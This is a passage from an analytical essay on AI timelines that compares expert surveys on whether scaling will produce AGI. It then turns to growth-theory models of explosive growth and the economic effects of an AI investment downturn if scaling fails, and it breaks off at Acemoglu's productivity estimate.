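People who work on AI are fairly well placed to weigh all these routes at once, including how likely the routes are to succeed or fail together. Some surveys have asked them whether scaling will produce AGI, and others have asked when machines will match people. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of what people in the field expect if scaling fails.

### How many researchers doubt scaling

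The clearest evidence of doubt about scaling is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conducted of its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and 19% worked in corporate research. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

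The 76% figure may reflect far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. People with strong opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to choose that topic.

"Current approaches" is also vague. Somebody who thinks language models only need a better memory and somebody who thinks neural networks are a dead end could both answer "unlikely". The answers on reasoning suggest that many of the doubts were fairly fundamental. Nearly 62% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, and a quarter put the minimum at three quarters or more. But it's unclear what counts as half symbolic, and a language model that writes proofs for a computer to check might qualify. AAAI's panel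 worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were new.

### When AI researchers expect human-level machines

The largest survey that asked for dates went to people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports answers from 2,778 of them, or 15% of those contacted, in October 2023. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Another estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both estimates were for when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone had adopted the machines.

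The answers were 69 years apart, even though these sound like nearly the same event. The table includes two earlier surveys of similar people, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| When people answered | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Not compared here | 2061 |
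| Late 2019 | Machines can do every or almost every task | Not compared here | 2060 |
| 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast of when AI could do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier in about a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers seem to have responded more to widely used products than to the scaling results behind them. If so, their forecasts could move later just as quickly after a few disappointing years.

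Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have held progress back the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms the least. But they thought all five inputs, which also included funding and training data, mattered substantially. This fits with the AAAI result, since people who see compute as one of several important inputs have less reason to expect that more of it will be enough. However, so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

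### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent timeline forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well at forecasting other events. The eighth survey wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

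The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as a person. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80% and, assuming it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

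The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts put a quarter of the remaining probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, ten years later than in the 2023 survey of AI authors. The panel, the definition and the requirement for agreement all differ between the two surveys, so the later date doesn't mean experts have become more pessimistic.

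If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, the same figures imply a chance of

$$\frac{0.80-0.40}{1-0.40} \approx 67\%$$

that it will by 2100. This is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year, far above the 0.25% from Davidson's rule. Many things other than a failure of scaling could delay AGI past 2050, such as a war or a long chip shortage, so the 67% isn't an estimate of what happens after failure. It does show that the typical expert wouldn't treat a disappointing quarter of a century as a reason to give up on AGI.

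Another question in the same wave comes closer to asking about TAI. Panelists assigned probabilities to how important AI will be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is a change like the rise of humans. Experts gave an average of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. This is well above the 20% or so they gave for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with medians, but the answers also suggest that experts think AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

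The wave also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary gives no results for it. The answers could show how many experts expect a shortage of compute to be an obstacle and how many expect a missing ability to be one. They wouldn't show how much longer AGI would take if it didn't arrive by 2040.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that the typical expert expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, but that expert still gave AGI an 80% chance this century. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which means it would more than double in eight months and then take at least three years to do so again. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view.

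### What the doubters' dates imply

None of these results is an estimate of when AGI would arrive if current methods fail. The closest is Sarma and colleagues' grouping of expert opinion, which links different views of scaling to dates.

| Position | View of current methods | When it implies AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Enough, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Need targeted new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
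| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Have fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | May well be enough, but adoption will be slow | Varies, with economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues drew these groups from published arguments and had language models draft most of the text, so the dates are best read as a description of the debate. Even the people who expect fundamental limits mostly differ from the maximalists by decades, not centuries, though "2050s or later" has no upper limit.

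People who doubt scaling do not always expect a long wait. Yann LeCun considers language models a dead end, yet in 2024 he gave a range of several years to a decade. Even the end of that range is more than ten years before the 2047 date from the survey of AI authors, most of whom presumably have a higher opinion of language models. However, LeCun has his own replacement to promote, and people tend to be optimistic about their own research programmes.

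We can estimate what the wider profession thinks with some arithmetic. Let $P$ be the average chance that people give human-level AI by some date, and $s$ the average chance they give that current methods will be enough. Even if those methods always delivered in time when they were enough, they could account for only $s$ of the total. The rest has to come from cases where they fail, so

$$P(\text{human-level AI by the date} \mid \text{current methods fail}) \;\geq\; \frac{P-s}{1-s}.$$

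If the 76% of AAAI respondents who said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" meant a 20% chance on average, and everyone else meant 70%, then $s$ is about 32%. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2047, so the chance by then if current methods fail would be at least $(0.50-0.32)/0.68$, or 26%. The table repeats this calculation for other values of $s$ and for LEAP's experts.

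| Average chance that current methods are enough | Minimum chance after failure: AI authors, by 2047 | LEAP experts, by 2050 | LEAP experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 25% | 75% |
| 32% | 26% | 12% | 71% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

If AAAI's respondents are typical, researchers implicitly consider human-level AI likely this century even if current methods do not succeed. This inference is weak because it combines one group's doubts about scaling with other groups' dates for human-level AI. LEAP's experts answered in 2026, after much more progress, and may be far more confident in scaling than AAAI's respondents were. If they gave scaling an 80% chance of being enough, it could account for all of their 80% probability of AGI by 2100, and the minimum probability of AGI by other means would be zero.

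The choice of question matters even more. When asked about occupations, AI researchers put the chance by 2100 at slightly under 50%. With $s$ at 32%, the minimum chance of transformative AI by 2100 if deep learning does not scale is then at most 26%, instead of 71%.

The older surveys offer a cruder check. Respondents in 2016 and 2019 gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2060. They answered before the scaling laws for language models were published, so they can't have been counting on today's systems. But deep learning was already doing very well at images and games, so many of them were probably counting on some version of it. A forecaster who used 2060 for a world where scaling has failed would still have to adjust the date for that failure.

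### Problems with the answers

Part of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations may come from how respondents imagined the work. Before estimating when machines could do every occupation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. These examples may have brought obstacles to mind. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have considered physical work or adoption when answering one question but not the other. Nobody knows which answer is more accurate, or whether either is accurate.

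A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. For the question about every task, the 50% date was 17 years away among respondents asked for years and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives both wordings equal weight.

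The distant dates also depend on curve fitting. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In the question about occupations, people who received fixed years gave their last estimate for 2073, 50 years ahead. Their curves after 2073 are extrapolations, which help to produce the date of 2116. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to the second half of this century, when many of the scenarios after a failure of scaling would take place.

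The 15% who replied may differ from those who didn't, although Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no large effect. Forecasts also varied with background. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be better than humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 about their opinions and worries. They object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that it treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

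Knowing how to train a network doesn't make someone good at forecasting, but a well-designed forecast can reveal disagreement better than a list of worries can. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within each expert's answers and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation in LEAP. A summary can still lose this information. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* complained that it presented the answers to one question as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, when panelists had judged which of the three scenarios would match reality best. The institute agreed to correct that.

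Sarma and colleagues also mention a suspicion that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The evidence is a limited set of old predictions, and the 2016 survey doesn't fit, because its date was 45 years away. The latest two surveys do fit, since the AI authors' date in 2023 and the LEAP experts' conditional date in 2026 were both 24 years away.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

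Events have contradicted many of the AI authors' other answers. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, AI proofs were already settling long-standing open problems. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more respondents chose computer and mathematical work than any other category, but AI has so far improved fastest in programming and mathematics.

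LEAP's experts were more optimistic about mathematics but too cautious about programming. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter gave 30% or less. They also expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed, although this meant solving only five of 15 problems. Three days before the wave 8 survey ended, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to what the median expert expected for December.

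Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did better but still underestimated progress.

Company leaders' forecasts came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years. He has an obvious commercial interest in people believing this. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the ones investing the most, so their spending isn't independent evidence for their predictions. But company leaders also see results before outsiders do, and over these 18 months that advantage seems to have outweighed their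 bias.

AI companies' dates for AGI are much less useful if deep learning does not scale. Someone who expects AGI by 2027 has put most of the probability on current methods succeeding, so the date contains almost no information about what would happen if they failed. Companies also have little reason to publish a forecast for the case in which their main product stops improving.

Todd's results have a similar limit, because he scored forecasts over 18 months when scaling was working. They are a good reason to raise the chance that scaling will be enough, and to expect TAI sooner if it is. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives TAI by 2100 a 95% chance if scaling is enough and a 40% chance if it isn't. If reading Todd raises the forecaster's chance that scaling is enough from 32% to 70%, the overall forecast rises from 58% to 79%. The 40% stays the same, because those 18 months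 did not test what happens if scaling fails.

The record could affect the 40% indirectly. Some forecasters may have been too cautious because they underestimated how quickly researchers get around obstacles, as happened when reasoning training followed the disappointing models of 2024. That would be a reason to expect a quick recovery from a small failure. For a large one, the better precedent is the stalling of earlier methods, where the best-known mistaken forecasts were too optimistic. Several of the field's founders expected human-level machines within a generation, but decades later no one had built them.

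## Economic history and growth theory as evidence for a transformation

The survey respondents were judging the prospects of AI, but economic history offers an argument for a transformation this century that can be made without reference to deep learning or any other kind of AI. Over thousands of years, the world economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger. According to the data in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One more tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

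### Extending the curve

David Roodman, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation to this history. As Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his estimates of world output start in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on $400 a year each. They end in 2019 at about $74 trillion. Without its random element, and leaving out wear and decay, his equation is

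$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}, \qquad\text{so the growth rate is } s\,y^{B}.$$

Here $y$ is world output, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If $B$ were zero, the economy would grow at a constant rate. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he estimates $B$ at 0.55. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate then rises by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about nine. Infinitely many doublings would take

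$$20\,(1 + 0.683 + 0.683^{2} + \cdots) = \frac{20}{1-0.683} \approx 63\ \text{years}.$$

The equation therefore reaches infinite output on a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to represent events like plagues and wars, hoping to make infinite output a possibility rather than a certainty, but it remained almost certain. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never getting there is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. No real forecast could be that certain. The chance is so small mostly because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

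Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. The time inventions take to spread is enough to prevent it, and when he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up to his model, explosive growth turned into a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look.

Davidson reports that the same model gives 2043 as the median first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. The dates of 2043 to 2065 in Karnofsky's table therefore appear to run from the median to the top of this range, which leaves out the earlier half of the distribution. The model gives a 10% chance of a date after 2065. Karnofsky warned against relying on the dates as a projection.

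The world economy had already fallen behind Roodman's curve when he published it. If output reaches infinity in $T$ years, the equation implies a growth rate today of $1/(BT)$. In 2019, with 28 years left, the implied rate was about 6.5% a year, but the economy had doubled since 2000, which requires only 3.7% a year. By the end of 2026 the curve implies almost 9%, about three times the world economy's actual growth rate.

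An earlier projection of this kind failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same sort of curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas matter so much because any number of people can use them at once. Two farmers who each need their own plough can use the same design. If there is enough land, doubling the number of farmers and ploughs doubles the harvest, and doubling the quality of the designs as well more than doubles it.

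The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this in 1993 by comparing five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. However, five regions is a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

The loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer led to more people. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

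A short model shows why this matters. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $K$ capital such as factories and tools, and $L$ labour:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}L.$$

The first equation gives output, and the second models how people produce ideas. As in the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

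Suppose first that labour is fixed. If $\alpha$ is a third, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, because there is nobody to run the extra machines, so building more of them can't sustain growth. Technology can't sustain it either, because its growth rate, $cL/A^{\beta}$, falls towards zero as $A$ rises. If the population instead grows at a rate $n$, technology settles at a steady growth rate of $n/\beta$, with more researchers making up for harder problems. That is a reasonable description of the period since 1900.

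Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including research. Labour becomes something a factory can build. Let $X$ be the stock of machines, some replacing workers and some serving as ordinary capital, in fixed proportions. If the economy reinvests a share $s$ of its output and we ignore wear and choose convenient units, then

$$Y = AX, \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = sAX, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}X.$$

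Doubling the machines now doubles output, so the economy could grow at the constant rate $sA$ without a single new idea. New ideas make it speed up. Dividing the second equation by the third gives $dX/dA = (s/c)A^{\beta}$, so $X$ eventually grows in proportion to $A^{\beta+1}$. Putting this back into the third equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{s}{\beta+1}\,A^{2}.$$

The growth rate of technology is now proportional to technology itself, which again leads to infinity in finite time. Harder ideas slow the process down but can't stop it, because the number of machine researchers grows fast enough to make up for them. Output grows in proportion to $A^{\beta+2}$, so this is Roodman's equation with

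$$B = \frac{1}{\beta+2}.$$

An American estimate that Roodman cites puts $\beta$ at 3.1, which makes $B$ about 0.2. The loop would therefore restart, but growth would speed up more gently than on Roodman's historical curve. If the stock of machines were growing 10% a year at first, for example, economic growth would take about 22 years to pass 30% a year. If ideas weren't getting harder to find at all, it would take between two and three years.

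The model requires only a substitute for human labour that people can make more of by spending money. Davidson notes that emulated brains would also work, and so in principle would artificial wombs. This flexibility is the most useful feature of the argument for someone who thinks deep learning will fail, because any of the rival research programmes could produce such a substitute.

### Davidson's study of explosive growth

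Davidson asked whether explosive growth might happen by 2100, to see whether economics gives a good reason to reject forecasts like Cotra's. If economists could be confident of 3% growth for the rest of the century, they could rule out TAI as she defines it.

Economists mostly do not expect growth to accelerate sharply this century. In the largest survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their average estimate was 2.1%. But the survey showed them growth rates for the twentieth century and did not mention the longer-run acceleration in growth or AI. The experts also rated their own expertise on the question at only six out of ten.

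He then compared the main theories of growth, asking what each one implies if machines can replace workers.

| Theory | How it explains steady growth since 1900 | What follows if machines replace labour |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves at a fixed rate | It assumes steady progress | Growth speeds up |
| Ideas get harder to find, but more people look for them | The two effects cancel out | Explosive growth, for realistic values |
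| New firms spread research spending more thinly | Competition holds growth steady | Growth could stay steady |
| Output, people and ideas feed each other | It can't, because people stopped responding to output | The old acceleration resumes |
| History moves in jumps | The industrial revolution was one jump | Another jump is possible |

Davidson gave a probability of about 75% to the second theory, that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century. Theories in which growth stays constant indefinitely are hard to build. Most work only if some quantity has exactly the right value, and the slightest change sends growth towards zero or infinity. The version with new firms avoids this problem, but it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated.

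He concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss TAI this century, and he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. Without AI that can replace workers, he thought growth would most likely slow.

### How good is the history?

Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of early world output are in effect estimates of population, and many of those are guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agreed that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but found almost nothing to show that this continued a much older trend, and a single jump fits the evidence at least as well.

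One commenter replied that this weakens the case less than it seems to. The commenter agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for year 1 would spoil the comparison. But growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the records are better, and a theory of separate jumps has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Another reply to Garfinkel pointed out that he had mostly tested Kremer's claim that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy ($B = 1$), whereas any $B$ above zero is enough for the curve to reach infinity.

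Roodman's own checks partly support Garfinkel. When he fitted his model only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high given what came before, and the four since 1990 were low. If growth followed a smooth curve with random shocks, the model's errors shouldn't be in the same direction several times in a row, so the industrial revolution was probably a break of some kind.

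Without a smooth curve, Roodman's date no longer follows, but growth could still jump again, as Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He cites a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson treated history as a series of growth phases, each much faster than the last. If the next phase followed the pattern, it could begin within a century, and the economy would double about every two weeks. I wouldn't put much weight on that number, because it extends a pattern of only a few phases.

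The steadiness of recent growth is a harder objection to answer. Ramani and Wang, who collect arguments against explosive growth, note that trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet. Davidson replies that none of those inventions could replace workers altogether, so they did not restore the feedback loop.

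The acceleration may also have ended because new ideas suddenly became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this with several growth models and found that if population had kept rising with output, growth would have kept accelerating even with research becoming as difficult as it did. He thought falling birth rates were the more likely explanation but that it was reasonable to be unsure. He also accepted that the lack of any sign of acceleration in economic data was a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040.

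### Tasks that machines can't do

The loop restarts fully only if machines can do all the work. The most serious objection is that they may do nearly all of it and still leave growth slow. In an essay summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones observes that a modern desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Computers made calculation almost free, but everything other than calculation then limited growth.

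Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. They treat output as the product of many tasks that all have to get done. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share $x$ of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

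$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Jones and Tonetti use a $\sigma$ of 0.3. The table applies their formula to three kinds of automation and shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.3 | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | Up 0.9% | Up 2% | Up 6% |
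| All cognitive work, about a third | Up 19% | Up 50% | 3.4 times as large |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times as large | 20 times as large | 8,000 times as large |

These are one-off gains. Once the economy has absorbed them, growth depends on how fast people improve at the remaining work. But the gains can still be large. A 3.6-fold rise in output over 20 years would by itself add more than six percentage points a year to growth. That is far below explosive growth, but most people would probably call it a transformation.

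Jones and Tonetti also simulate gradual automation in which machines help produce ideas. If machines improve across the economy at the rate they have in American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If they improve as fast everywhere as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

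Their evidence on past automation is weaker than the precise dates suggest. To measure how much work machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was over the decades. They call this measurement heroic. Their baseline estimate for private business is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If automation really went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

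Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

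Past automation seems a poor guide to the effects of a machine that could learn any job, because such a machine, unlike a combine harvester, could move to whichever task was limiting output. Davidson similarly suggested that companies might eventually automate every essential task, or reorganise their work to avoid the tasks they couldn't automate. He gave less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, though he said he had spent very little time on the question.

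The objection is much stronger against AI that lacks an important ability. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that limit production. If scaling fails because AI never acquires good judgement, for example, judgement becomes the bottleneck, and making AI better at programming would add little to growth.

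### A cause without a date

Davidson's figure of 10% for explosive growth by 2100 comes from multiplying two lower limits. He gave at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and at least a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth:

$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 10\%.$$

Only the second number comes from economics. For the first, he pointed to surveys of AI researchers, Cotra's model and his own statistical priors. The surveys and the model rely at least partly on deep learning, so someone who assumes that scaling has failed can keep the one in three but has to replace the 30%. His statistical rule gives 17% by 2100, which lowers the result to about 6%. Removing half of that 17% for deep learning leaves 9%, which lowers the result to 3%.

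Roodman's dates can't fill the gap. His curve depends on extra output producing extra workers, which stopped happening before 1900, and his equation doesn't include the invention that would make it happen again. If that invention arrives in 2035, the old acceleration could resume soon afterwards, but if it never arrives, the curve has no bearing on the future. Explosive growth may also begin long after the invention. With the 22-year delay from the earlier example, machines that first replaced workers in 2080 would come too late to cause explosive growth by 2100.

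Economic history weakens the argument that TAI is too strange to take seriously. The economic growth rate has risen tenfold twice before, so another rise of that size would have precedents. The speed would be new, because the last tenfold rise took about five centuries and the next would have to fit into 74 years. These precedents are a reason to raise a very low probability of TAI if it is low only because the economy has always grown by a few percent a year. They don't address doubts that researchers will find a substitute for human labour this century, and neither does growth theory, which assumes that invention.

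## Economic growth if scaling fails

Davidson thought growth would most likely slow this century without AI that can replace workers. If scaling failed, that AI would arrive later or never, and companies would probably cut the AI investment that now supports growth. The cut would lower growth within months, but existing AI would keep spreading for decades and make up some of the loss. After that, growth would depend mainly on how many people do research and how hard new ideas are to find.

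### AI investment in recent growth

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as fast as in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision from 3.4% to consumer spending and business investment, much of it in AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%.

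These numbers make AI look more important to growth than it is, because American companies import many of the computers. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a $1 million server from Taiwan adds $1 million to investment, which is then subtracted as an import. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, Federal Reserve, 2026) accounts for this by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the paper estimates that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the estimate as 0.63 points out of 1.6%, probably because it used a different release of the GDP data.

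Estimates for 2025 varied far more. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to computing equipment and software, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist estimated that AI investment contributed about zero for the year. Much of this gap comes from how they treat imports. The Federal Reserve's method is a reasonable compromise, though it counts some spending unrelated to AI.

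Adding up contributions also doesn't show what would have happened without the boom. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that data centres compete with other projects for construction workers, and that investment in other buildings has been falling since the start of 2025. If AI investment fell, some of those workers would go back to building homes and offices. But AI has also raised share prices, and people spend more when their shares are worth more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth merely stopped rising in 2026, American growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. That is roughly as much as AI investment contributes.

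### What a sharp fall would do

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies held their spending on AI chips and data centres at its present level, almost 1% of world output, this spending would stop adding to growth but wouldn't reduce it. If they halved the spending within a year and nothing else changed, world growth would be about half a percentage point lower that year.

In practice, share prices and lending would fall too. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Bloomberg have each estimated the effects of a downturn. The IMF's estimate is in its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026). The OECD and Bloomberg estimates are in 冯's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026), an article on AI's risks to the world economy. AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026) adds the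 OECD's figure for 2028.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | Growth 0.4 points lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy stays expensive, shares fall and investors demand more for taking risks | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | American shares fall 20%, credit tightens and data-centre investment pauses | Output 1.3% lower in the first year, with American growth close to zero |

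The OECD expects the world economy to grow 3.3% in 2027 without such a shock, so it would still grow in all three scenarios. Bloomberg's scenario is the closest to a failure of scaling, because it is the only one in which companies stop building data centres. But they stop only temporarily, whereas investment might take many years to recover if models had stopped improving. The OECD's figure includes the effect of expensive energy, so it overstates the harm from falling AI shares alone.

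A crash could happen even if scaling hasn't failed. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that stronger competition could reduce expected profits and investment, even if AI makes the economy more productive. But a crash could also help cause scaling to fail. According to 冯, the OECD expects that disappointed investors would raise borrowing costs and delay or cancel data centres, leaving less compute for developing AI later.

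The chips left over from a crash would also lose value quickly. The computing power that a dollar buys in leading AI chips has been rising 49% a year. If that continued, a chip bought today would provide only about 14% as much computing power per dollar as one bought five years from now. Researchers could rent the old chips cheaply for a while, but not for decades.

### What existing AI could add

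Even if AI never improved again, companies would still be learning to use it. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published a simple and influential estimate of how much this could add:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

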